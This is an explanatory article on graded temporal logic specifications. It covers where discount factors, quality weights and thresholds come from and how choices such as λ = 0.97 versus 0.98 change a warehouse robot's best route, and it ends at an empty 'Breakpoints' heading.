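# Where the numbers in graded temporal specifications come from: discount functions, quality weights and thresholds

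## What is a graded specification, and which numbers does it need?

A temporal specification states precisely how a system should behave over time, for example that every request gets an answer, that the lift never moves with its doors open, or that the robot eventually reaches its charger. Engineers check finished systems against these specifications and also use them as goals for algorithms that build controllers or train learning agents. A classical specification is either satisfied or violated, whereas a graded specification gives each behaviour a score from 0 to 1, so that a system that does the job well can score higher than one that barely does it.

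The score depends on numbers that somebody has to choose: how fast value decays while the customer waits, how much half a success is worth, and what score is good enough. A different choice can rank a different behaviour highest.

### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

Suppose a delivery robot in a warehouse has to reach a depot and stay out of a restricted area. It moves once per time step, starting at step 0, and all that matters at each step is whether it is at the depot and whether it is in the restricted area. The sequence of these facts over a whole run is a *trace*.

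*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, is a formal language for statements about traces. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) it has operators for time. F p ("eventually p") holds if p is true now or at some later step. G p ("always p") holds if p is true at every step from now on, and X p ("next p") if p is true one step from now. There is also an "until" operator, from which one can define F and G. The robot's task comes out as

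F depot ∧ G ¬restricted.

A warehouse robot's actions have uncertain outcomes because wheels slip and people block corridors. The usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the robot's next action based on what has happened so far. Once the policy is fixed, every set of traces has a probability, and the usual aim is to find a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning agents that work from LTL formulas, defines an optimal policy this way.

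By that standard, a robot that delivers at step 10 and a robot that delivers at step 10,000 are equally good, provided both stay out of the restricted area. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, start from the same complaint. Their example is a server that must eventually grant or deny every request. LTL gives the same verdict whether the server answers at once or after a long wait, whether it grants or denies the requests, and whether any request came in at all.

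LTL has only two verdicts, so adding a deadline, such as "reach the depot within ten steps", cannot express degrees of lateness. Almagor and colleagues considered this approach and found it too weak. A deadline, or any fixed nesting of X operators, divides the future into finitely many zones, with everything beyond the last cut in a single "far" zone. Under the ten-step deadline, arriving at step 10 counts fully, while arriving at step 11 or step 10,000 does not count at all.

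Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) observe in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* that yes-or-no formulas often give a learning agent a reward only once the whole formula is satisfied, so the agent gets little feedback before then. They use a graded version of LTL on finite traces to give the agent more feedback.

### Quality operators

Almagor and colleagues split quality into two parts, one about which of several outcomes happens and one about when, and they extend LTL once for each. The first extension is LTL[F]. (The F in the name stands for a set of functions that the specifier chooses, and has nothing to do with "eventually".) Each formula now has a *satisfaction value* on each trace:

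- A basic fact scores 1 if it is true at the current step and 0 if it is false.
- "Not" turns x into 1 − x, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "x implies y" takes the larger of 1 − x and y.
- X φ has the value that φ has one step later. F φ has the highest value that φ reaches at any step from now on, and G φ the lowest.

With only these rules, every value is still 0 or 1 and the logic is ordinary LTL. The grades come from functions the specifier adds, called *quality operators*. Two simple ones are multiplication by a constant and the weighted average w·x + (1 − w)·y. For example, the robot may be allowed to leave its parcel in a locker next door, which the specifier thinks is worth 0.6 of a proper delivery. The goal is then F(depot ∨ 0.6·locker), and a run that reaches the locker but never the depot scores 0.6.

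The authors' own example describes a server that should grant each request at once and keep the grant in force for two turns. With the average written out, the formula is

G(request → (¾·grant + ¼·X grant)).

Suppose a request arrives at step 5. Grants at both steps 5 and 6 give ¾ + ¼ = 1, a grant at step 5 alone gives ¾, and a grant at step 6 alone gives ¼. The paper describes ¼ as the value for delayed grants, but under the semantics above this holds only for a delay of exactly one step, since a grant that first comes at step 7 gives 0.

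The G in front matters as much as the weights, because it takes the lowest value over the whole trace. If a server handles ninety-nine requests perfectly and is one turn late with the hundredth, its score is ¼. A trace without any requests scores 1, because an implication with a false premise is fully true. Almagor and colleagues handle such empty successes in a related formula by adding the conjunct ¬(¾·G ¬request), which introduces one more number, ¾. The conjunct's value is 1 − ¾ = ¼ when no request ever comes and 1 otherwise, so the idle server gets at most ¼.

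### Discount functions

The second extension handles delay. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) defines a *discount function* η as a strictly decreasing function that maps each delay 0, 1, 2, … to a number between 0 and 1 and tends to 0 as the delay grows. The paper's examples are λ^i, for some discount factor λ between 0 and 1, and 1/(i + 1). The logic keeps the ordinary operators and adds a discounted "until", which multiplies the value of whatever happens i steps ahead by η(i). Discounted F and G can be defined from it.

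With exponential discounting the two operators have simple values on a single trace:

- F_λ p is λ^n, where n is the first step at which p is true, and 0 if p is never true.
- G_λ p is 1 − λ^n, where n is the first step at which p is false, and 1 if p is never false.

The second value follows from the first because "always p" is the same as "not eventually not p". If the robot first enters the restricted area at step m, then F_λ restricted has value λ^m, and its negation has value 1 − λ^m.

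Give the robot two routes. The shortcut clips the restricted area at step 2 and reaches the depot at step 3. The detour stays clear of the area and arrives at step 10. With λ = 0.9:

| Route | F_λ depot | G_λ ¬restricted | Both (the smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.9^3 = 0.729 | 1 − 0.9^2 = 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Detour | 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349 | 1 | 0.349 |

The detour scores higher than the shortcut, but discounting the G has changed what the prohibition means. Under G_λ, a later violation scores higher than an earlier one, so a robot that enters the restricted area at step 50 still scores about 0.995 on that half of the task. A specifier who means "never" should leave the G undiscounted, in which case the shortcut scores 0 whatever λ is. Almagor and colleagues' logic allows this because it still contains the plain operators. The variant in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted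 LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) does not, because every temporal operator, including X, carries a discount factor below 1, and the discount must be exponential.

These logics also discount values without summing them, so the value of F_λ depot depends only on the first visit to the depot. A reinforcement learner normally collects a discounted sum of rewards, so a second visit would increase its total.

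### From traces to policies

A policy produces many possible traces, and their scores have to become one number. Almagor and colleagues rate a system by its worst trace. Almagor and Kupferman (2016), in *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, instead maximise the expected satisfaction value, given a probability distribution over the inputs. Alur and colleagues do the same for MDPs. In their notation the value of a policy π for a formula φ is

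J(π, φ) = E[⟦φ, ρ⟧],

where ⟦φ, ρ⟧ is the satisfaction value of φ on a trace ρ, and E averages over the traces that π produces, each counted with its probability.

Suppose the robot can take a corridor or a ramp, and ignore the restricted area. The corridor gets it to the depot at step 3 half the time and at step 10 the other half, when someone is in the way. The ramp always gets it there at step 6. For F_λ depot with λ = 0.9, the corridor's expected value is (0.729 + 0.349)/2 ≈ 0.539 and the ramp's is 0.9^6 ≈ 0.531, so the corridor is slightly better. If each route is rated by its worst trace, the ramp is much better, at 0.531 against 0.349. Plain LTL rates them equally, since both reach the depot with probability 1.

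Taking expectations also makes the discount factor determine how delay trades off against the risk of never delivering. With λ = 0.9, a robot that delivers at step 3 with probability 0.48 and otherwise never delivers scores about 0.35, practically the same as one that is certain to deliver at step 10. Someone who chose λ = 0.9 only to express that sooner is better may be surprised by this trade-off.

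### Robustness and weighted signal temporal logic

Robots produce measurements as well as true-or-false facts, and *signal temporal logic* (STL) is the relative of LTL that handles measurements. Its basic statements are inequalities of the form h ≥ 0, where h might be the distance to the edge of the restricted area, negative once the robot is inside. *Robustness* is a signed number for how far a signal satisfies or violates a formula. It is h for a basic statement, the minimum for "and" and G, and the maximum for "or" and F, while "not" flips the sign. A robot that never comes closer than 0.4 metres scores 0.4 on the prohibition, and one that strays 0.2 metres inside scores −0.2. A signal that meets an "eventually" at step 1 gets the same robustness as one that meets it at step 5. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) therefore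 adds positive weights to subformulas and time steps, for instance weights that shrink like γ^(t−1) to favour early success. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) uses a more compact version in which each weight multiplies a score, so that a conjunction scores min(w₁·r₁, w₂·r₂), with r₁ and r₂ the scores of its parts. In either version a weight cannot change the sign of a score, so no choice of weights ranks an unsafe trace above a safe one. When the robot meets a requirement, giving it a heavier weight shrinks its score under the 2020 paper's normalised weights, which makes that score more likely to be the minimum that sets the conjunction's score, whereas plain multiplication enlarges it and makes this less likely. Copying weights from one version to the other can therefore reverse the emphasis.

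### The numbers a specifier has to supply

Each discounted operator needs a discount function, and operators in the same formula can use different ones. In F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p, an example from Alur and colleagues, λ₁ sets how much it matters that a stretch of p begins soon, and λ₂ sets how much it matters that the stretch is long. The specification's writer also chooses the function's shape. Under 1/(i + 1), the deliveries at steps 3 and 10 score 1/4 and 1/11, compared with 0.729 and 0.349 under λ = 0.9.

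A graded specification also needs weights, such as the 0.6 for the locker and the ¾ for a grant that lasts one turn. Weighted STL can attach a weight to every time step, so a single "always" over steps 0 to 20 can need twenty-one.

A yes-or-no answer also requires a threshold v. In the version of model checking that Almagor and colleagues solve for discounted LTL, a system passes if its satisfaction value is at least v. For the robot with λ = 0.9 and v = 0.5, a delivery at step 6 (0.531) passes and one at step 7 (0.478) fails. Almagor and Kupferman also use a threshold, maximising expected quality among systems whose quality stays above it with probability 1.

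Training a learning agent can require more numbers. Adalat and Belardinelli turn each formula into a monitor, a small machine that reads the trace and outputs rewards. The specifier gives every formula a scalar weight and sets a penalty, either zero or negative, that the monitor gives for the rest of the trace after a safety violation.

### Three senses of "arbitrary"

It is tempting to call all these numbers arbitrary. The word can mean three different things here, and it helps to keep them apart.

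A number may be *open*, meaning that the intent behind the specification does not settle it. The warehouse manager wants parcels delivered promptly and has never thought about whether a step of delay should reduce the value by ten per cent or twelve. Both numbers fit what she wants, so the question of which one she meant may have no answer. Almagor and colleagues call quality "a rather subjective issue" and leave it to the user to weight what he finds important.

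A number may also be a *convention*, meaning that some other number would have done just as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), most conventionalist theories in philosophy share the idea of alternatives that are in some sense equally good, and the usual comparison is the choice of a measuring standard such as the metric system. Weighted STL has a clear example. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) moves all the weights in a formula down to its basic statements and proves that multiplying the resulting weights by one positive constant leaves every ranking of signals unchanged. Suppose route P stays 1 metre clear of the restricted area and stops 0.3 metres inside the depot, while the distances for route Q are 0.4 and 0.5 metres. If we multiply each distance by its weight and take the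 smaller result as the score, weights of 1 and 2 give P a score of min(1, 0.6) = 0.6 and Q a score of min(0.4, 1) = 0.4. Weights of 10 and 20 give 6 and 4, so P still ranks first. Equal weights of 1 give 0.3 and 0.4, so Q ranks first. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the weights but not on their scale, though the scale also matters if the scores are compared with a fixed threshold.

Whether a number is a convention therefore depends on the rest of the problem. If the robot's only goal is F_λ depot and outcomes are deterministic, every λ between 0 and 1 ranks the deliveries by arrival time, and 0.9 is as good as 0.95. In the earlier choice between the corridor and the ramp, however, λ affects the ranking. The corridor ranks higher at λ = 0.9, but at λ = 0.95 it is worth about 0.728 and the ramp 0.735, so the ramp ranks higher.

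In the remaining sense, which is the worrying one, a number may be *unreasoned*. It changes what the system does, but whoever chose it had no reason to choose it over the others. In the example of the shortcut and the detour, with both operators discounted, the detour won by 0.349 to 0.19 at λ = 0.9. At λ = 0.8 the shortcut scores min(0.512, 0.36) = 0.36 and the detour scores 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, so the best route now runs through the restricted area. A specifier who typed 0.8 because it looked like a sensible discount factor has made a safety decision without noticing. An open number need not be unreasoned, because a reason can come from outside the original intent. If the parcels hold something that loses a tenth of its value at every step, that is a reason to choose 0.9. People who set discounts have also offered several other kinds of reason.

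The ¾ in the request-and-grant formula is open, because 0.7 or 0.8 would fit the wish for an immediate grant that lasts two turns just as well. For a single request it is also close to a convention, because any weight strictly between ½ and 1 ranks the full grant first, the short grant second and the late grant third. Whether the exact weight matters beyond this ranking depends on how the scores are used.

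## Where do discount functions come from, and what could justify one?

Discounted LTL allows any discount function that strictly decreases with delay and tends to 0. Almagor and colleagues show that their results also hold if the function tends to another number, such as ½ for a specifier who is ambivalent about the far future. Someone has to choose one of these functions, and the reasons given in published work usually concern the algorithm rather than the task.

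### Discounts that suit the algorithm

Some papers use a discount factor only as an illustration. In *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014) explain the logic with λ = ½, so an event at step 3 scores 1/8 and an event at step 10 scores less than a thousandth. Alur and colleagues draw a graph with λ = 0.99 and note that another value would only rescale its time axis. Neither paper recommends its value for real tasks.

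Other choices keep a computation feasible. To check whether a system's score reaches a threshold v, an algorithm has to deal with infinitely long traces, and discounting helps because late events hardly count. Nakagawa and Hasuo call the point after which nothing can change the answer an "event horizon". For a discounted "eventually" and v = 0.5, the horizon is step 6 at λ = 0.9 and step 68 at λ = 0.99. Almagor and colleagues prove that with exponential discounting the problem is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as for plain LTL. (Roughly, the memory needed grows only polynomially with the input, though the running time may grow exponentially.)

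This result no longer holds if a formula may contain both a discounted operator and the average of two satisfaction values. Model checking then becomes undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. A single discount function is enough to cause this. Multiplying values by constants does not make model checking undecidable. A specifier who wants a 50-50 trade-off between arriving soon and staying out of the restricted area for long therefore cannot count on an exact check. Nakagawa and Hasuo's algorithm avoids the problem by looking for a path whose score is within a margin ε of the best possible one. It works for averages and any other monotone and continuous quality operator, although averages make it considerably slower. If a small margin is acceptable, undecidability is little reason to give up averages.

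Using one λ throughout a formula also makes things easier for the algorithm. Alur and colleagues prove that with a single shared factor there is always an optimal policy with finite memory, and they show how to compute it. With two factors there may be none. In their counterexample a robot waits in a first state for a random number of steps k₀, stays in a second state, where p₁ holds, for as many steps k₁ as it chooses, and then moves to a third, where p₂ holds. The formula is F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p₁ ∧ F_λ₂ p₂, with λ₁ smaller than λ₂, and its value is the smaller of

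λ₁^k₀ · (1 − λ₂^k₁) and λ₂^(k₀ + k₁).

A longer stay in the second state raises the first number and lowers the second, so the best k₁ lies close to the point where they are equal. For λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, that point is at 7.2 steps if the robot waited one step, 13.7 if it waited ten and 23.2 if it waited twenty. The robot therefore has to remember how long it waited, and no finite memory is enough because the wait can be arbitrarily long. If both factors are 0.9, the two numbers are equal at about 6.6 steps, however long the robot waited.

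That is a good mathematical reason to share one λ, but sharing it may not suit the warehouse manager, because "answer the operator" and "recharge at some point today" would then lose value at the same rate per step.

### Discounts that make learning possible

Alur and colleagues have another reason for discounting when the agent does not know the transition probabilities and must learn by trial. They want a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. Given a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability, this guarantee bounds in advance how often the learner will use a policy more than ε worse than the best. The bound may depend on the size of the problem and of the formula, but not on the unknown probabilities. No algorithm can give this guarantee for plain LTL.

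Their example has one safe state and two actions. Each action either keeps the robot in the safe state or, with some probability, drops it into a state it can never leave. For one of the actions that probability is 0, and for the other it is a small number δ. The robot does not know which action is which, and its task is to stay safe forever.

Under plain LTL, always taking the right action scores 1 and always taking the wrong one scores 0, because even a tiny risk, repeated forever, eventually leads to an accident. If δ = 0.0001, the robot can try the wrong action a thousand times and still have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no accident. More trials would reveal this δ, but δ might be smaller, so no number of trials fixed in advance is always enough.

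If the "always" is discounted, any risk too small for the learner to find has too little effect on the score to matter. A robot that stays safe for k steps then scores 1 − λ^k. For λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, always taking the wrong action has an expected score of about 0.990, compared with 1 for the right one, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.01 may use either. If δ is 0.01, the wrong action's expected score is only about 0.50, but a few hundred trials will usually reveal the danger.

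The learner has its guarantee because the discounted specification treats the two actions as nearly the same. But with δ = 0.0001, the wrong action drops the robot after 10,000 steps on average, and a specifier who meant "forever" would not consider that close to success. Alur and colleagues mention one alternative, fixing a time horizon and using LTL on finite traces, but this also changes the meaning of formulas. "Again and again p" (G F p) and "from some point on always p" (F G p) both come to mean that p holds at the last step.

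Learnability also does not single out a value of λ, the largest discount factor in the formula, because the guarantee holds for every λ below 1. But a larger λ requires planning further ahead. The algorithm in Alur and colleagues' proof plans for about log ε / log λ steps and ignores the rest. For ε = 0.01, this is 44 steps at λ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. The planner also keeps the history of observed facts over those steps, so a λ near 1 can be impractical.

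### Tuning the factor during training

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) contains the most concrete advice on choosing a factor, though it concerns a different factor, β. The method translates a plain LTL formula into an automaton, and the formula holds if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. The learner earns 1 − β at each visit, and later rewards are discounted by β after an accepting state and by γ after any other state. As both factors approach 1, with γ approaching much faster, the expected return approaches the probability of satisfying the formula.

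So a larger β is better for correctness, but a smaller one usually makes training more stable. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest starting small and raising β until the algorithm stops converging or becomes unstable. If the behaviour should appear within H steps, they suggest keeping β^H reasonably large, for example above 0.05. This requires a β of at least about 0.970 for H = 100, and about 0.997 for the 1,024-step horizon of their robot experiments.

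They also note that when β is too small, a policy that visits an accepting state at each of the first 1,000 steps and then never again may get a higher return than one that visits every 1,000 steps forever, though only the second satisfies the formula. The 0.05 rule does not prevent this. The maximum return is 1, and if β^1000 is exactly 0.05, the first policy gets 1 − β^1000 = 0.95. The second would get a higher return only if γ were within about 0.0000002 of 1.

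So the advice is a sensible way to get training to work, but the resulting number mostly reflects the training. With a more stable algorithm, the same task would end up with a higher β. Using the same procedure to choose λ in a discounted formula would also be risky, because raising λ changes the goal, whereas raising β brings the learner closer to a fixed goal, the probability of satisfying the plain formula.

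### λ as the chance of surviving another step

A better justification would tie λ to something measurable, such as the risk that the task ends early because the robot breaks down or the customer cancels. If the task survives each step with probability λ, independently of the past, it survives n steps with probability λ^n, which is the value of F_λ depot for a delivery at step n. The score is then the probability that the parcel arrives before the task ends. The specifier could estimate λ from maintenance and cancellation records. With λ = 0.99, the mean life of a task is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps.

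Numbers estimated from such records may well differ from those in the papers. A robot that takes ten steps per second and fails once every three years takes about a billion steps between failures, so λ would be about 0.999999999 and would hardly discount anything. If the MDP already contains a breakdown state, a discount for breakdowns counts the same risk twice.

Uncertainty about the risk changes the shape of the discount. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, mention two papers, by Sozou and by Dasgupta and Maskin, that interpret discount functions as uncertainty about such hazard rates. Suppose the specifier considers every value of the per-step survival probability λ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of surviving i steps is then the average of λ^i over that range, which is 1/(i + 1). Almagor and colleagues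 use this non-exponential discount function as an example, so it too can be interpreted as a chance of survival.

The interpretation works for a single "eventually". It also works for a single "always", since 1 − λ^m is the chance that the task ends before the violation at step m, and for two eventualities joined by "and", since the smaller of λ^n and λ^m is the chance that the task survives until the later event.

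The survival reading fails when "eventually" and "always" occur together. In the earlier example, the shortcut has a violation at step 2 and a delivery at step 3. The robot can deliver without a violation only if its task survives until step 3 and ends before step 2, which is impossible, so the probability is 0. Discounted LTL gives the shortcut 0.19 at λ = 0.9 and 0.36 at λ = 0.8, because it computes the two probabilities separately and takes the smaller. A consistent survival reading would rank the detour first at both values of λ.

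The interpretation also fails for nested operators. Let λ = 0.9, and let p hold only at steps 0 to 4 and 6 to 10. If the trace ends at a random step, "from some point on always p" is true when p holds at the last step. The last step falls in the first block with probability 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.410 and in the second with probability 0.218, for a total of 0.627 (summed before rounding). "Again and again p" has the same probability, because the two formulas mean the same on a finite trace. Discounted LTL gives neither formula this value. According to Alur and colleagues, F_λ G_λ p takes the value of the best unbroken block of p, which here is the first, worth 0.410. G_λ F_λ p gets the value 0.686.

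F_λ G_λ p can still be read as a bet. A player who knows the trace names a starting point in advance, and wins if the task survives to that point and p then holds until a second, independent clock runs out. A specifier is unlikely to mean this. Nested operators have caused trouble before. Alur and colleagues say that geometric LTL, an earlier logic for learning agents by Littman and colleagues, has no clear semantics for them. If the hazard is real and the formula contains more than one simple operator, it seems safer to model the hazard as a state in the MDP.

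### λ as a half-life

Another possible justification is that delay really does reduce value. If a parcel loses half its value every h steps, then λ = 2^(−1/h), so a half-life of 30 steps gives λ ≈ 0.977. A factor of λ = 0.9 corresponds to a half-life of 6.6 steps, and λ = 0.99 to one of 69. A warehouse manager can probably judge half-lives more easily than discount factors.

The choice of λ also sets the trade-off between delay and the risk of never delivering. Since delivery after h steps has half the value of immediate delivery, being certain of it has the same expected value as a 50% chance of immediate delivery and a 50% chance of none. A laboratory can measure how fast a medicine loses potency, but that measurement doesn't show whether the hospital would accept this gamble, since a late dose of half strength may be useless.

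Value also need not decay exponentially with delay. Suppose a hot meal is fine for 20 minutes and unpleasant after 40. An exponential discount with a half-life of 30 minutes removes 37 per cent of the value in the first 20 minutes, when the customer notices no difference. Almagor and colleagues' logic would allow a function that falls very slowly at first and steeply later, so the reasoning used to choose the rate of decay can also be used to choose the function's shape. Alur and colleagues' learning results, however, cover only exponential functions.

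A measured loss still looks like the best reason for choosing a particular λ for a single "eventually". But different goals usually have different half-lives, and a formula that gives each goal its own half-life is no longer guaranteed to have an optimal policy with finite memory.

### λ depends on the length of a step

A half-life of 30 steps can be converted to seconds only if the length of a step is known. If a controller with λ = 0.9 acts once per second, a delivery after ten seconds comes at step 10 and scores 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349. If an engineer upgrades the controller to act twice per second, the same delivery comes at step 20 and scores 0.9^20 ≈ 0.122. To keep the old score, the engineer has to replace λ by its square root, about 0.949, since (√0.9)^20 = 0.9^10. In general λ = e^(−ρΔ), where Δ is the length of a step in seconds and ρ is a rate per second. The rate ρ describes only how quickly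 the score falls with delay, while λ also depends on how often the controller acts.

Forgetting the correction can change what the robot does. In the earlier choice between the corridor and the ramp, the ramp wins at λ = 0.95. If the engineer halves the step length and leaves λ alone, the corridor takes 6 or 20 steps and the ramp 12, and the corridor wins, 0.547 to 0.540. Nothing about the warehouse or the manager's wishes has changed. (An undiscounted "next" has a similar problem that no square root repairs, since "granted at the next step" now means half a second later instead of one second.)

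Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point by comparing discounts with interest rates, which are higher per year than per month. He adds that small changes near 1 have large effects. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, unending reward by over 10 per cent. In discounted LTL, it also raises the score of a delivery at step 100 by about a tenth, from 0.366 to 0.405. A factor near 1 is therefore not very precise when given to two decimal places.

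### Time consistency

The usual argument for exponential discounting is that it keeps plans stable. Gan and colleagues credit Robert Strotz with proving in 1955 that only discounting by a constant factor is *time-consistent*, meaning that an agent does not abandon its plan merely because time has passed. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans gave what Pitis describes as the first axiomatic treatment of discounted utility. Its central axiom, stationarity, is roughly that delaying two options by the same amount should not change which one is better.

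The hyperbolic discount 1/(i + 1) violates this. Suppose the robot has one parcel and can either leave it in the locker at step 10, worth 0.6, or take it to the depot at step 12, worth 1. At the start, the locker scores 0.6/11 ≈ 0.055 and the depot scores 1/13 ≈ 0.077, so the robot plans to go to the depot. At step 10 the robot is at the locker and recomputes. The locker now scores 0.6 and the depot, two steps away, scores 1/3, so the robot uses the locker instead. Under exponential discounting, the choice depends only on whether λ² exceeds 0.6, however far away both places are, so at λ = 0.9 the robot prefers the depot (0.81) throughout.

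Gan and colleagues show that a discount factor that changes over time can also reverse an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With a factor of 0.95, it plans to wait for the 110. If its factor has dropped to 0.75 one step later, it prefers the 100. They treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game against its later selves, and prove that such games have equilibria. Deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is very hard (EXPTIME-hard), whereas an optimal policy for a constant factor can be computed in polynomial time. Laboratory subjects also reverse their preferences in this way, but that does not justify designing a robot to do so.

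How much this counts against hyperbolic discounting in a specification depends on the step from which the robot measures delay. The reversal happened because it restarted the clock at step 10. If it keeps scoring the whole trace from step 0, the locker is still worth 0.055 and the depot 0.077, so it keeps to its plan. It also keeps to its plan if the discount represents an unknown hazard. A task that has survived ten steps is probably not very risky, and under the earlier assumption its chance of surviving two more is 11/13 ≈ 0.85, so the depot still beats the locker. A robot with a hyperbolic discount does have to keep track of the time, which it would not need to do with an exponential one.

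Exponential discounting also does not guarantee consistent choices over time once a formula combines several goals. Alur and colleagues discuss G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, where p could stand for "the robot is waiting at the loading bay". The specifier wants the robot to wait for late parcels but also to leave soon. If it leaves after k steps, the score is the smaller of 1 − λ^k and λ^k, and at λ = 0.9 the best choice is k = 7. If the robot waits one step and then applies the formula afresh, the best choice is again to wait seven steps. A robot that does this at every step never leaves, which scores 0. Strotz's result concerns discounted sums of rewards and does not carry over to a logic that takes minimums. The robot can avoid the problem by remembering how long it has already waited. Alur and colleagues translate formulas into a *reward machine*, a finite automaton that reads events and outputs rewards,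 which stores the information the policy needs.

So time consistency is a decent reason to prefer exponential decay for a single delayed goal, particularly if the robot replans. It doesn't help choose λ, since 0.5 and 0.999 are equally consistent.

### Pitis's case against a fixed factor

Pitis thinks that even the constant factor needs an argument and that nobody has given one for general use. His example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Walking on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up.

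To complete the example, suppose jumping from the middle to the low path at once is worth 80, and waiting one step first is worth 70. From the high path, heading down at once is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60. If each move has a fixed reward and γ = 0.9, the reward r for one more step on the middle path must satisfy 70 = r + 0.9 · 80, so r = −2. Staying there forever is then worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. On the high path, 60 = r + 0.9 · 70, so r = −3, and staying there forever is worth −30. The intended values were 0 for the middle path and 50 for the high path, so this model puts the two paths in the wrong order. Changing γ does not help, because with these numbers staying on the high path is always worth exactly 10 less than staying on the middle one.

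One might answer that such preferences are irrational. To meet this objection Pitis lists seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the others say that actions the agent would never take make no difference, that its preferences among plans stay the same before and after it acts, and that the very distant future matters less and less. From these he derives

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)].

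Here U is the value of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π, R is a reward, and s′ is the next state. The factor Γ may vary with the state and action. In the cliff example, all the intended values follow from a factor of 0.875 and a reward of 0 for staying on the middle path, and a factor of 0.5 and a reward of 25 for staying on the high path. The preferences satisfy the axioms, including the one about consistent plans. Consistency therefore rules out a factor that depends on how far in the future an event is, but allows one that depends on the agent's current state.

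Γ can exceed 1, as long as there is discounting in the long run. Meyer and Epstein had each arrived at the same formula earlier but kept the factor at or below 1. They assumed that every conceivable sequence of events has a value within fixed bounds, and repeating a step with a factor above 1 would push the value past any bound. Pitis replies that many such sequences can never happen. A chess player, for instance, doesn't need to evaluate a game in which someone plays the same pawn move again and again.

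The best defence of the fixed factor is a theorem in Pitis's own paper. For every γ in [0, 1), exactly one reward function gives the correct value to the optimal policy and to every single deviation from it. The designer could therefore choose any γ and adjust the rewards to match, which would make γ a convention. But to write down those rewards, the designer must already know the value of optimal behaviour from every state. The theorem also covers only optimal behaviour and single deviations from it, so the order of two worse policies may still be wrong, as the cliff example shows. This matters because a trained agent rarely ends up with the optimal policy. Pitis proves that the true loss is a linear function of the loss in the fixed-γ model, but a smaller loss in the model does not always mean a smaller true loss.

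This defence is even weaker for graded specifications, because it relies on the designer being able to choose a reward for every state and action, which a temporal formula does not allow. The formula and its discount functions fix the score of every trace. Even if each operator has its own λ, a delivery loses value at the same rate whether the robot is waiting in the cold store or in the sun, unless the specifier writes a separate subformula for each case.

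Research on variable discounts continues, and *AdaGamma* (2026), on state-dependent discounting, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), on general discounting, both cite Pitis. But his proposal makes discounts harder to justify, because it replaces one unexplained number with one for every state and action. His axioms are about preferences between whole policies from given starting states, and Pitis admits that people have no obvious way to express these. He suggests asking instead for long-run totals, because they do not depend on the step length and people may find them easier to interpret, though he did not test whether they do. One such total is how much an agent's presence in one state should count towards its later presence in another.

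## How much does the best behaviour change when the discount changes?

A specifier who cannot justify choosing λ = 0.98 over 0.97 has no problem if the same policy is best for both, but the best policy can differ. Suppose the goal is F_λ depot and the robot has two routes. The risky route reaches the depot in 2 steps with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot gets stuck and never arrives. The sure route always takes 10 steps. The expected scores are 0.8·λ² and λ^10, which are equal at λ = 0.8^(1/8) ≈ 0.9725, so the risky route is better at 0.97 and the sure route is better at 0.98.

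| λ | Risky route | Sure route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.753 | 0.737 |
| 0.98 | 0.768 | 0.817 |

At λ = 0.97 the robot takes the risky route and one parcel in five never arrives. At λ = 0.98 every parcel arrives, but a successful delivery takes five times as long. A parcel loses half its value in about 23 steps at 0.97 and about 34 steps at 0.98, so a manager who estimates "about thirty steps" has not been precise enough to determine which route the robot should take.

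The scores change much less than the behaviour. At λ = 0.97, taking the sure route would lower the score by only 0.015. But that figure is itself computed with λ = 0.97, so without a reason for choosing 0.97, there is no reason to trust that the loss is small.

The same calculation works for any pair of routes. If the longer route takes d extra steps and removes a risk δ of never delivering, the two are equal at λ = (1 − δ)^(1/d), which is roughly 1 − δ/d for small risks. Turned round, it gives the number of extra steps that the robot will take to remove a given risk:

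| λ | Risk of 20% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 223 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 2,231 | 100 | 10 |

With λ = 0.99, the robot walks at most one extra step to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing the parcel. Many people who choose 0.99 probably think it makes the robot very patient.

### Breakpoints

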